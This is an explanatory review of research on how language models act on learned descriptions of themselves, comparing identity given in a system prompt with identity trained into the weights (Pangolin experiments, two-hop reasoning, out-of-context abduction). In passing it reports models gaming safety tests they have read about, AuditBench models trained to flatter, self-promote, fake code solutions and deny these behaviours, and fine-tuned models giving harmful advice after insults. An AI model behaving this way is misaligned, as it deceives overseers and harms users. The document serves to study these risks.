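# Identity in the system prompt or in the weights: how it affects a language model's use of learned descriptions of itself

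## What are the two steps when a model acts on a description of itself?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. It learns to do this from a huge body of writing, including some about AI systems, such as news stories about chatbots, company announcements, and research papers on how a given model behaves in a safety test. So a model may well have learned descriptions of itself. For it to act on them as descriptions of itself, something has to connect it with the system they name. The developer may have trained the model to go by that name, or someone may have put the name in the text the model is processing.

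Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented an example small enough to take apart. Pangolin is a fictitious chatbot. A model's training text includes the sentence "Pangolin answers in German", but no sample of Pangolin actually speaking German. Later a user asks, in English, what the weather is like today, and the model replies "Es ist sonnig". Nobody asked for German. To get there from the training text, the model needs two facts:

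- I am Pangolin.
- Pangolin answers in German.

A model that doesn't know its own name can't tell that the sentence about German applies to it, and a model that knows only its name has no reason to reply in German. The training data deliberately contains no German samples. A model trained on hundreds of German replies would continue to reply in German even without using a description, so its German would not be evidence that it had used one.

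The identity hop is the step from "the one answering now" to a name or developer. The description hop is the step from the name to what people have written about the model with that name. The name Pangolin is the bridge, meaning the item that links the two facts. The vocabulary comes from research on two-hop questions. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", where the bridge is John Lennon. That question contains the song's title, which the model can use to find the bridge. But the question about the weather doesn't refer to the model, so the only cue for the identity hop is that it is the model's turn to write.

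Besides recalling both facts, the model must be able to do what the description calls for. Aardvark, another of the invented chatbots, responds to the name of a country with that country's international calling code. A model playing Aardvark can pick the right task and still fail because it does not know the code for Zimbabwe. This requirement is the same whether the model's identity comes from the system prompt or the weights.

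### Weights and context

To support regulation, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for separating a model from the system around it. A component belongs to the model if the system needs it to produce outputs, training changes it, and it usually stays fixed after release. Weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, meet all three conditions. A system prompt is text that a developer or operator places before the conversation, often beginning "You are ...". It can influence the output a great deal, but it fails the test because it is an input and contains no parameters.

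The context is all the text the model processes when it produces the next word: the system prompt, the user's messages, any documents a search tool has fetched, and any part of the reply it has already written. An operator can edit the system prompt in a minute to run the same weights under another name, but changing a name in the weights requires further training.

That training has two phases, which *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. The resulting model is not yet an assistant, and it may continue a question with another question because questions often follow questions in its training text. Post-training turns it into the assistant that users talk to. Developers continue the next-word training on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well, and they commonly add reinforcement learning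 from human feedback, which strengthens the kinds of reply that people prefer. Further training on a smaller body of text is called fine-tuning. Researchers also use it to teach a model invented facts, called synthetic facts to distinguish them from the natural facts the model learned in pretraining.

A model with an identity in its weights usually learned it in post-training, where developers can include dialogues in which the assistant gives its name and maker. *Who Put the I in AI?* points out that nobody at that stage checks the network's internal states. The training directly produces a model that writes "I am Pangolin" when someone asks. The model may still be unable to use that name to recall other facts about Pangolin, because it often learns those facts in pretraining, from articles written in the third person, and learns its name from dialogues in the first person. The name and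 the facts may never have appeared in the same document.

A model can combine such facts in writing or silently. If it writes "I am Pangolin, and Pangolin answers in German" before replying, researchers call the written part a chain of thought. Combining the facts inside the network, without writing the intermediate step, is called latent reasoning. Once the model has written "I am Pangolin", the name is in the context, just as if an operator had put it there. In latent reasoning, the name may be present only in the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes to predict the next word.

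Out-of-context reasoning means using facts learned in training that are not in the prompt. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines it slightly differently, as reasoning whose steps do not appear in the context, and gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably worked out the year, 1989, without writing it down. Its reasoning is both latent and out-of-context. Reasoning can also be only latent, as when a model silently combines two facts from its prompt, or only out-of-context, as when it recalls two facts from training and writes out every step.

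### The four arrangements

The identity and the description can each be in the context or in the weights. In every row below, the user asks the same question about the weather.

| Identity | Description | What the prompt contains besides the question | What the model must recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In context | In context | "You are Pangolin. Pangolin answers in German." | Neither fact |
| In context | In weights | "You are Pangolin." | Pangolin answers in German |
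| In weights | In context | "Pangolin answers in German." | I am Pangolin |
| In weights | In weights | Nothing | I am Pangolin, and Pangolin answers in German |

When both facts are in the context, the model has to connect two sentences, which is close to ordinary instruction-following. Operators give a model this task whenever they write a persona into a system prompt.

When the prompt gives the model its name and the description is in the weights, the model has to use that name to recall what it learned in training. A company could create this situation accidentally by giving its assistant a name that already has a reputation in the pretraining text.

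A model whose identity is in its weights can receive a description of itself in context, for example when a search tool fetches an article about Pangolin. The article then contains all the information about Pangolin that the model needs, but the model has to supply the fact that the article is about itself.

When both facts are in the weights, the prompt contains neither "Pangolin" nor any hint of German, so the model has to supply its own name and then what it has learned about Pangolin.

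When the description is in the weights, the model has to recall one fact from memory if its identity is in the prompt, and two if its identity is also in the weights. The second fact doesn't necessarily make the task harder. A name that post-training has repeated thousands of times might take almost no effort to recall. Evans's slides, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, also list two possible mechanisms: the model may retrieve the facts one after the other when it answers, or training may already have combined them. A model trained to identify as Pangolin could therefore, in principle, have come to store "I answer in German" as a single fact. This can't happen when the model gets the name only from a system prompt, because the prompt arrives after training is over.

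### Knowing about Pangolin and knowing that one is Pangolin

Philosophers studied the identity hop in people long before chatbots existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) defines a self-locating belief as one about the believer's own place or circumstances, and contrasts it with a belief about what the world is like. One metaphor is a person who has a complete and accurate map but doesn't know where to put the "you are here" arrow.

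Berglund and colleagues explain self-locating knowledge with a hypothetical example in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia. He reads in a newspaper that the actor Brad Pitt must take a daily medication for a severe health problem. He will not look for the medication until it occurs to him that he might be this Brad Pitt. In the terms of the table, the description is in context and the identity is missing.

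More facts about Brad Pitt would not help him unless one of them led him to see that he is Brad Pitt. Perry (1979) made this argument in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* with a story about following a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He was looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper and stopped to fix the sack in his own cart. His belief that John Perry was making a mess explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. Had he taken himself for de Gaulle, a belief that de Gaulle was making a mess would have explained his stopping just as well. An explanation of the model's German reply likewise needs both the description "Pangolin answers in German" and the model's identification of itself as Pangolin.

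Perry also imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook. They agree on which of its sentences are true but disagree about where they are. Similarly, suppose two models have learned from identical documents about Pangolin and Aardvark, and one is called Pangolin and the other Aardvark. Both should reply "Pangolin" when asked which chatbot answers in German, but only the model called Pangolin should answer in German when asked about the weather.

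None of this requires a model to have beliefs or a sense of self as a person does. Berglund and colleagues offer a definition purely in terms of outputs. A model $M$ knows a proposition $\phi$ if it outputs "Yes" to every input that means "Is $\phi$ true?". For the self-locating part, let $R_M(y \mid x)$ be the reward that $M$ gets for output $y$ on input $x$. The condition is then

$$\text{knows}_M\big(\text{argmax}_y\, R_M(y \mid x) = \hat{y}\big) \;\Rightarrow\; M(x) = \hat{y}$$

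The formula means that if the model knows that $\hat{y}$ is the best output for $M$ on this input, it produces $\hat{y}$. The left side is a fact about a system called $M$, which any well-read model could know, while the right side is an action that only $M$ can take. Berglund and colleagues offer the formula only to show that the idea can be formalised, and they don't claim that it is an especially good formalisation. It does separate two tests that are easy to confuse. We can ask a model whether Pangolin answers in German, or we can ask it about the weather and check which language it replies in. A model that answers the first question correctly may not reply to the second in German.

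### Names, developers and categories

The model that is replying can be identified by its name, "Pangolin", by its developer, Latent AI in the invented example, or by a category such as "AI assistant" or "large language model". Each of these can link the model to different descriptions. The sentence about German is attached to the name, while a sentence like "Latent AI's models decline to discuss politics" would apply to every model from that company. Much writing about AI is about no particular product, and the danger Berglund and colleagues had in mind involves this general kind of description. A model that has learned from research papers how developers test language models might exploit flaws in those tests. To do so, it would need to know that it is a model of the relevant type, but not necessarily what it is called.

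The number of facts a model must recall also depends on which identity the prompt uses. In one version of the chatbot example, the prompt refers to "Latent's AI assistant", or to the assistant with a 64k context window (a limit on how much text it can process at once), while the documents about answering in German use only the name Pangolin. The model must then recall two facts: that Latent's assistant is Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. Putting an identity in the prompt saves a step only if the description is attached to that identity. A system prompt that begins "You are a helpful AI assistant" gives only the category, so the model has to recall its name and developer from its weights, if it can.

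Berglund and colleagues included a name or other designation in the prompt in their chatbot experiments, but a model with a trained identity may not have one there. It would then have to recall its identity from the weights, along with the description. Models often fail to combine two separately learned facts without writing out their reasoning, so needing this extra fact could make the task much harder, or hardly any harder if the name was trained thoroughly. When a description is in the weights, how does moving the identity from the prompt to the weights change a model's ability to act on that description?

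## Does naming an AI in the prompt help a model act on what it has read about that AI?

Naming the AI helped a lot in the experiments that come closest to a direct comparison. Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, then tested them with prompts containing either a chatbot's name or an indirect label such as "Latent's AI assistant". GPT-3-175B did what the description called for on about 37% of questions when given the name, while no model averaged more than 9% when given the label. But neither prompt relied on a name that the model had learned as its own. The gap shows how much worse models do when they have to recall one more fact, and it bears only indirectly on identity in the weights.

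The experiments, from 2023, used four sizes of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, and two sizes of LLaMA-1, which Meta released in 2023. All were base models, which had been pretrained but not post-trained, so they had no assistant name that could compete with Pangolin. Because current models are far more capable, the differences between conditions are now more interesting than the scores.

### Repeating a description is not enough

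Each of the seven chatbots had one task and 100 test questions. A model's score is the share of correct replies, averaged over the seven tasks. A simple program marked the replies for most tasks. For example, a language detector checked whether Pangolin's replies were in German, and a text search looked for the right calling code in Aardvark's.

In Experiment 1a, the simplest version, the training text contained one sentence about each chatbot, repeated 300 times. GPT-3-175B trained on this text for up to five passes. The test prompts named the chatbot, but the model still scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues attribute this difference to noise in the scoring of one task. One pass produced a better score than five, so too little repetition alone doesn't explain the low scores.

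For Experiment 1b, ChatGPT rewrote each description in 300 different ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". The rewritten sentences were checked by hand, and none contained an example of the behaviour. The prompts still included the AI's name, and GPT-3-175B now reached 17%.

Adding demonstrations to the training text raised this to about 37%. There were 50 sample exchanges for each of three other chatbots, and neither these chatbots nor their tasks were in the test. In one exchange, the prompt tells the model that it is Oryx. The reply starts with the reasoning "I am Oryx, so I must respond in French" and then answers in French. The demonstrations therefore included worked examples of both hops. With demonstrations but no paraphrases, the score stayed at the baseline.

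These are the scores by task, with paraphrases, demonstrations and the name in the prompt:

| Chatbot | Task | GPT-3-175B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Reply "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" to everything | 100% | 98% |
| Raccoon | Give the antonym of an adjective | 70% | 31% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 60% | 0% |
| Narwhal | Say whether a text is positive or negative | 10% | 35% |
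| Kakapo | Extract the name from a text | 10% | 0% |
| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

The average combines very uneven scores across tasks. Quokka's task is the easiest by far, probably because the descriptions contain the required reply word for word. A model can get full marks just by learning to put that phrase after "Quokka". Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored 60% on this task, compared with 10% on Narwhal's and 0% on the other five. Narwhal's scores are also hard to interpret, because its task has only two possible answers. LLaMA-13B could have reached 35% by naming a sentiment in 70% of its replies and choosing which one at random.

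Raccoon and Aardvark provide better evidence because their descriptions don't include the answers, such as "cold" as the opposite of "hot" or 263 as Zimbabwe's calling code. To answer correctly, GPT-3-175B had to use the name to identify the task and then recall the answer from pretraining.

The models had more trouble acting on the descriptions than remembering them. Berglund and colleagues also asked them what a given chatbot does, using questions that had not appeared in training, and with enough data even the smallest models answered almost perfectly. Larger models were better at acting on the descriptions. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with ten tasks, none of them Quokka's, so it doesn't depend on the fixed phrase.

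### Replacing the name with an alias

Experiment 1c replaces the name in the prompt with one of two aliases, such as "Latent's AI assistant" for Pangolin, so the model has to recall the name without writing it out before it can use the description. Berglund and colleagues added 200 documents per chatbot that link the aliases to the name without mentioning the chatbot's task.

The best result was 9%, from LLaMA-13B. To see what the name was worth, this has to be set beside the same model's score with the name, not beside the 37% of GPT-3-175B. LLaMA-13B's average over the seven tasks in the table is

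$$\frac{0.98 + 0.31 + 0.00 + 0.35 + 0.00 + 0.00 + 0.00}{7} \approx 0.23$$

The two prompts differ only in how they refer to the AI. The prompt with the name contains "Pangolin is given the input", followed by the question and then "Pangolin:" for the model to continue. The prompt with the alias replaces "Pangolin" in both places with "The AI assistant with a 64k context window". In this comparison, replacing the name with the alias lowered LLaMA-13B's score by 14 percentage points, or about three-fifths.

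For LLaMA-13B alone, that loss could come almost entirely from one phrase. Quokka's phrase accounts for 14 of the 23 points, and a model that lost only that phrase would average 9.4%, almost exactly the score with aliases. The published scores by task cover only the runs with the name, so they can't show whether LLaMA-13B got worse across tasks or just stopped reciting the phrase.

The results for GPT-3-175B are clearer. Even without its score on Quokka's fixed phrase, it would have averaged about 23% when the prompt named the AI, mostly from antonyms and calling codes. When the prompt used an alias, it can have scored no more than 9%, the score of the best model, LLaMA-13B. Its score on the other tasks must therefore have fallen by more than half, so the fixed phrase can't explain the whole drop.

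The two experiments also differ in their training text. Experiment 1b used 3,150 documents and Experiment 1c used 5,300, because 1c added alias documents and some extra demonstrations. The additional text probably didn't dilute the descriptions much. When Berglund and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training data for Experiment 1b, scores dropped only modestly, even when web text made up 80% of the total. The extra demonstrations should have helped, since they show the auxiliary chatbots reasoning from alias to name to task, for example from "Reshape's memory efficient AI assistant" to Barracuda and from Barracuda to French. Even after training on these written-out chains, the models mostly failed to complete the chain for the test chatbots without writing out the steps.

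It is tempting to turn the two scores into an estimate of how often LLaMA-13B worked out the name. Suppose that it acts on the description only if it first finds the name, and that a name it has found silently is as useful as one in the prompt. Then

$$P(\text{finds the name} \mid \text{alias}) = \frac{P(\text{acts} \mid \text{alias})}{P(\text{acts} \mid \text{name})} \approx \frac{0.09}{0.23} \approx 0.4$$

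The second assumption is the weak one. The model may have found the name more often than this but been unable to use it, because a name that exists only in the activations may be a poorer cue than a name in the text. The experiment can't distinguish failing to find the name from failing to use it.

### How far this carries over to a trained identity

Experiment 1c is sometimes the nearest available test of identity in the weights, because the model has to recall the name "Pangolin". But the prompt still identifies a particular assistant with a third-person label, and the model looks up whom the label refers to. Someone with no connection to Latent could do the same after reading the company's announcements. A model whose post-training gave it the name Pangolin would have no label to look up.

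That difference could make the task easier or harder. The model learned the link between alias and name from 200 documents per chatbot, shared between two aliases, whereas post-training may reinforce an assistant's name far more heavily. But the alias at least prompts the model to recall a name. A question about the weather doesn't, so a model might never recall its own name when answering, however well it knows that name.

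Including "Pangolin" in the prompt specifies which chatbot is replying, but it also repeats a word from the documents that describe Pangolin. This match could help recall even if the prompt didn't identify the chatbot, so it may explain some of the advantage of naming it.

### What "You are Pangolin" adds

Most of the prompts in these experiments don't tell the model that it is Pangolin. They ask it to predict what Pangolin would say, which is closer to completing a script than to taking on an identity. Berglund and colleagues tried several wordings in Experiment 1b, and GPT-3-175B's average varied a good deal:

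| Prompt | GPT-3-175B |
|---|---|
| "You are Pangolin, responding to a user in training", with room for a line of thinking | 42% |
| "Pangolin is given the input", then the question and "Pangolin:" | 37% |
| "How would Pangolin respond to this?" | 34% |
| The question after "Input:", then "Pangolin:" | 29% |
| A line of Python code that calls Pangolin as a function | 19% |

The prompt that assigns the identity outright scored best, but it differs from the others in more than its use of "you". It also has the format of the training demonstrations and invites the model to write its reasoning before it answers. In Berglund and colleagues' example, the model first writes that as a German-speaking model it must respond in German, which puts the description in the context before the answer. They found no significant advantage overall for prompts that can elicit written reasoning, and the second-largest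 GPT-3 model did worse with "You are Pangolin" (20%) than with the plain wording in the second row (29%). They didn't test a "You are Pangolin" prompt that left no room for reasoning, so this comparison doesn't show what the second person contributes.

Placing a worked example from another chatbot before the question, as a hint, made the model do worse. Scores fell from 34% to 8% for "How would Pangolin respond to this?" and from 19% to 5% for the Python prompt.

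On the German task, the prompt's layout can matter more than whether the prompt contains the AI's name. GPT-3-175B never answered in German in the table of tasks above, even though those prompts contained the name Pangolin. In Experiment 1c, the prompt had only an alias, which requires the model to use an extra fact, yet GPT-3 models replied in German to most of Pangolin's questions when the prompt used the "Input:" layout. Because the two results come from different layouts, they don't show that an alias works better than a name. That comparison would require using the same layout for both.

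Berglund and colleagues regard the German replies as their best evidence that the models combined two facts, because the questions were in English and nothing else in the prompt pointed to German. This evidence would be stronger with a count of how often the same layout produced German under other chatbots' aliases. The success was also isolated: without German in the average, the "Input:" layout scored about zero in Experiment 1c, and only two layouts scored above zero at all.

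### With the task itself in the prompt

Some of these failures happened because the models were bad at the tasks, not because of names or memory. To find out how much this mattered, Berglund and colleagues put the instruction in the prompt, for example "Answer the question in German", after a few worked examples of following other instructions. This version mentions no chatbot, so the model doesn't have to recall a description or decide who it applies to.

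Every model did better with the instruction written in the prompt than from memory, in both the name and alias comparisons. Small models struggled even with the written instruction, so their low scores partly reflect limited ability at the tasks themselves. The gap between following a written instruction and following a remembered description widened from the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to the 175-billion-parameter one. The largest model was much better at the tasks, but its ability to use what it had read about the chatbots had not improved as much.

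Models therefore did best when the prompt stated the task, next best when it named the AI, and worst when it used an alias. The gap between the first two results doesn't cleanly measure the description hop, because the prompts with instructions also included worked examples that the other prompts lacked.

### From the behaviour to the name

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on questions and answers about Pangolin, Albatross and a new chatbot, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. Albatross was changed to answer only "yes" or "no", always wrongly. The training data contained 300 questions and answers about each chatbot and, again, no samples of the chatbots speaking.

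They then ran the inference in the opposite direction. The model received a conversation in which the assistant had already answered some questions in the manner of one chatbot, and a final message asked for its name and how it behaves. If the earlier replies were in German, a model that has read about Pangolin can work out that it is supposed to be Pangolin. This kind of reasoning, from an observation to its best explanation, is called abduction. For it to count as abduction here, the replies have to make the right name more likely than it was before:

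$$P(\text{"Pangolin"} \mid \text{German replies}) > P(\text{"Pangolin"} \mid \text{no replies})$$

The right name also has to be more likely than the other chatbots' names. GPT-4o met both conditions for Pangolin. After one or more replies in German, it called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when there were no earlier replies. The next most common of the three names, Axolotl, came up less than 1% of the time.

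That was the only success. GPT-4o did not reliably recognise Albatross, and it was less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's behaviour than before. GPT-4o mini failed with all three. Imran and colleagues suggest that the names Albatross and Axolotl may be harder to produce because they take more tokens. But they point out that this wouldn't explain why GPT-4o was also better at describing Pangolin's behaviour than the other chatbots'.

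The training text may have made the Pangolin result easier to get, because some of its questions describe a behaviour and ask for the name. One asks which chatbot to use for answers in German, and the answer is Pangolin. Berglund and colleagues had found that the order matters: a model they fine-tuned on a sentence identifying a man as the mayor of a town did not supply his name when the prompt began with the town and the office. GPT-4o may therefore have learned part of the inference during training, but it still had to recognise actual German replies as a case of "responds in German", a behaviour it had only seen described.

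The 49% is surprising because nobody had told GPT-4o that it was Pangolin. The system message in its fine-tuning data described it only as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and the answers described Pangolin in the third person. Without this fine-tuning, GPT-4o did not identify itself as any of the three chatbots. One simple explanation is that the fine-tuning made the three names very prominent, so the model tended to give one of them when asked its own name. Even so, training on descriptions of a chatbot was enough to change what the model called itself.

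In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o to behave like Axolotl in seven rounds, each with a higher share of words beginning with vowels. The version that had already read about Axolotl learned faster. Half of the words in its replies began with vowels after four rounds, while a version without the descriptions took seven to reach that level. It also called itself Axolotl more often at first, but this peaked after the second round. From the sixth round on, it used the name less often than before the training started, even though it was behaving more like Axolotl than ever. The model may have been forgetting the name as the training went on.

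Imran and colleagues offer two explanations for the results. The model may silently infer the description from the German replies and then the name from the description. Or training may have stored the name and the description so close together that activating one activates the other. To tell these apart, they suggest asking a question such as whether the model is named after an amphibian. An association might produce the name, but answering that question takes a further step of reasoning. Neither explanation shows whether the model can use a name it has inferred. To test that, researchers would have to give Pangolin a second trait that the conversation doesn't reveal and see whether the model displays it.

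### Names in the prompts of newer models

Chatbot operators commonly name the AI in the system prompt. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports the system prompts that three chat products output when asked. ChatGPT's prompt, from July 2025, opened with "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", and those for Gemini and Claude also had identity cues in their first two lines. Many users therefore talk to an assistant whose identity is in its context as well as in its weights.

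Researchers who teach models about an invented AI often do the same. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a post-trained model, to play "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research". They gave each version one of 14 behaviours that an auditor would want to catch, such as flattering users, promoting itself, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Some versions learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and others from 40,000 generated documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers observed PRISM-4 behaving that way. The second method, synthetic document fine-tuning, resembles the Pangolin experiments but uses over a hundred times as many documents per behaviour.

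At test time, a system prompt identified the model as PRISM-4 and named its developer, but didn't mention the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the documents were enough to produce the behaviour under this prompt. That is a large advance on 2023, when GPT-3 needed demonstrations to reach 37% on much simpler tasks. The released models are weaker evidence because their strong scores don't depend on descriptions alone. A later stage of training, which taught them not to admit to the behaviour, also included 1,000 conversations that demonstrate it.

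The result shows that a modern model can act on what it has read about an AI when the prompt gives it that AI's name, but not how much the name contributes. Sheshadri and colleagues compare the trained models with Llama 3.3 before the training, which measures the effect of the training as a whole. To measure the effect of the name, one could run the same trained model with "You are PRISM-4" and again with another name. If the flattery persisted under the other name, the documents would have changed the model's general habits, and naming PRISM-4 in the prompt would have little effect.

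This is a real possibility, because models can pick up behaviour from third-person text even when the text doesn't tie that behaviour to a particular name. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after someone insults them. The characters' names change from story to story, and none of the characters is an AI. In ordinary chats afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on only harmless stories, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

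These stories show the behaviour in dialogue, so they are closer to demonstrations than the descriptions of Pangolin are. In a second experiment, the dialogue did not demonstrate the behaviour. The characters' body language suggested that they disliked working on spreadsheets, but they never said so and their advice stayed good. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

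The assistant's resemblance to a character seems to take the place of the name. In further experiments, *Story Imprinting* gave helpful characters one quirk and dismissive characters another, and the assistant mostly took on the quirk of the helpful ones. When a system prompt made the assistant unhelpful and dismissive, it took more from the dismissive characters. So a prompt can affect which learned descriptions a model acts on without naming anyone, by setting what kind of character is speaking. A category may work in a similar way. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies the effect of text about AI on later behaviour, opens its test prompts with sentences such as "You are an AI assistant", which give the model a category but no name.

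## Can a model silently combine two facts it learned separately?

Models can sometimes silently combine two facts they learned separately. They have done no better than guessing when both facts are invented and come from separate documents. They succeed on some questions when at least one of the facts is a real one from pretraining, and newer models succeed on more.

If a chatbot's name is only in its weights, it has to combine that name with what it has read about the chatbot of that name to act silently on the description. The Pangolin experiments don't test this ability cleanly, because a model can know that Pangolin answers in German and still be bad at German. Balesni and colleagues instead used ordinary facts about people and asked questions with one-word answers. They called the first version of their paper *The Two-Hop Curse*. In 2025 they gave it a milder title and added an experiment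 in which a model did combine two facts from separate sources.

### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues generated 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a city called Showing." The names are odd because each had to be a single token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes in one step. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on questions and answers about these people, with 30 wordings of each.

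For 450 of the chains, the training data covered everything: who Russ's spouse is, where Hay was born, and where Russ's spouse was born. The combined question came with two kinds of answer, one that spelled out the reasoning and one that gave the city immediately. For the other 243 chains, the models saw only the two single facts. The total is

$$450 \times 4 \times 30 + 243 \times 2 \times 30 = 68{,}580$$

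questions and answers, and 13,500 of them show a model answering a combined question in one word. The models therefore had plenty of practice with the format. The test was to say where the spouses in the 243 incomplete chains were born.

All four models could recall the individual facts, and they did well on the combined questions when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they scored at chance. If the 243 correct cities are all different, someone guessing randomly among them would be right about 0.4% of the time.

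Accuracy alone could hide a partial success. A model might give the correct city a probability of 2%, about five times what guessing would give it, and still prefer another city every time. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, which for each question is

$$-\ln P(\text{correct city} \mid \text{question})$$

A model that guessed would have a loss of about 5.5, and giving the correct answer a probability of 2% would lower that to 3.9. The researchers compared the average loss on the correct answers with the average after shuffling those answers among the questions. For Llama and Qwen, the two models whose loss they could compute, the two averages stayed almost identical to each other throughout training, so these models weren't close to combining the facts.

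Llama's silent answers were at chance level with every mix of training examples, though leaving out examples of written reasoning made it much worse at reasoning in writing. Two interventions inside the network, meant to make it combine the facts silently, also failed.

A researcher would create the same arrangement by teaching a model in some documents that it is Pangolin and in others that Pangolin answers in German. Going by these results, the model wouldn't answer in German unless it wrote its name first. The scores with aliases in the chatbot experiments, at most 9%, fit this fairly well.

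### Both facts in one document, or both in one prompt

Llama 3 8B did better when the two facts were next to each other in training. Balesni and colleagues put the sentence about Russ's spouse and the sentence about Hay's birthplace in the same document, always in that order. The model then answered some combined questions correctly without writing any reasoning. Putting sentences about the couple's heights and love of climbing between the two facts made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy but left it above chance. With ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss was still lower than for shuffled answers.

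This is weak evidence of reasoning in two steps. If a document is about one couple, it contains only one city, so the model can learn to associate Russ with Showing without using Hay. If the document also covers three other couples, it contains four cities. A model that had learned only which cities appeared alongside Russ and picked one at random would be right 25% of the time, far above the 0.4% for guessing among all the cities.

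For a chatbot, though, a direct association might be enough. A training document could create one by having the assistant introduce itself as Pangolin and then mention that Pangolin answers in German.

Balesni and colleagues also tested Llama without any fine-tuning. They put the two facts about the target couple in the prompt, mixed in random order with facts about ten other couples, and the model again scored above chance. Both facts were in the prompt, as in a system prompt that reads "You are Pangolin. Pangolin answers in German", so the model didn't have to recall either one. The result therefore isn't evidence that giving only a model's name in the prompt helps it use descriptions from training.

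Newer models can silently combine two facts given in the prompt. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) took chains of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with invented ones so that models couldn't answer from memory. They listed each chain in the prompt among 16 decoys and switched off written reasoning. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three families of models with public weights, answered 100% of the two-step questions correctly.

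Even so, having all the information in the prompt isn't always enough. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models random networks of 50 to 60 points, written as lists of links. The same three models could almost always name a point's direct neighbour, but they could name a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. This task is harder than following a chain of facts because the model also has to rule out direct neighbours. A system prompt with a name and a description is much more like a chain of facts.

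### One invented fact and one real one

Llama 3 8B learned in fine-tuning that Scala is the favourite programming language of an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. It could already have learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. To name the creator of Nadia's favourite language, it has to combine these facts without writing "Scala". Balesni and colleagues built 17 datasets of this kind, each with about 20 invented facts, and tested 63 types of question that require combining two facts.

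The model answered over 99% of the questions about the invented facts, about 65% of those about the real facts, and about 20% of the combined questions. Part of the shortfall is missing knowledge. If the model can answer a combined question only when it knows both facts, then

$$P(\text{combined answer correct} \mid \text{knows both facts}) \approx \frac{0.20}{0.99 \times 0.65} \approx 0.31$$

So the model combined the facts about three times in ten when it had learned both. This estimate is rough because it treats learning one fact as independent of learning the other, and it averages over question types on which the model's scores differed widely. Some types also have few possible answers, which makes guessing easier. But the loss was well below the loss for shuffled answers, which guessing alone wouldn't produce.

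Three in ten is low, but it is far better than the complete failure with two invented facts. Balesni and colleagues found that the learning rate, the number of training passes and the use of paraphrases don't explain the difference.

Suppose a model has read about a chatbot called Pangolin in pretraining, and its developer then gives the model that name in post-training. The link from the model to the name is new and the link from the name to the description is old, just as the link from Nadia to Scala is new and the link from Scala to Odersky is old. By analogy, the model should sometimes be able to use the description silently.

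The order is reversed when a developer takes an assistant that already has a name and trains it on new documents about itself, because the name is then the old fact and the description is the new one. The experiment with Nadia doesn't cover this case, so it doesn't show whether a model can combine an established fact with a new one that comes later in the chain.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested both orders with OLMo-7B, another model with public weights. To test the new fact as the first link, they taught the model that an invented person lives in Tokyo, then checked whether it expected people in that person's city to speak Japanese. To test the new fact as the last link, they taught it that this person is the mayor of Tokyo, then asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji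 temple.

Each test had 20 people and 20 cities. The score is the position of the correct answer when the model's 20 options are sorted from most to least probable, counting from 0, so random ordering would average 9.5. For the language question, the average score fell from 9.25 before training to 0.00 afterwards, so the correct language was always the top option. For the mayor question, it fell from 9.50 to 1.80, so an average of almost two wrong names still ranked above the right one.

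The model can therefore use a new fact at the end of the chain, but less reliably. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B also did worse with that order. All these results depend on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. When Feng and colleagues roughly tripled it, OLMo still learned the facts but became significantly worse at combining them. If a developer trains a model on documents about itself, the learning rate alone could therefore cause the model to act on few of the documents, even if it remembers them all.

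Research on knowledge editing, which changes a particular fact by altering a model's weights directly instead of training on documents, is less encouraging. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark to check whether a model also updates what follows from the edited fact. For example, if an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, one test asks for the profession of Prince's sibling, so the edited fact comes first in the chain. Another asks for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, so the edited fact comes last.

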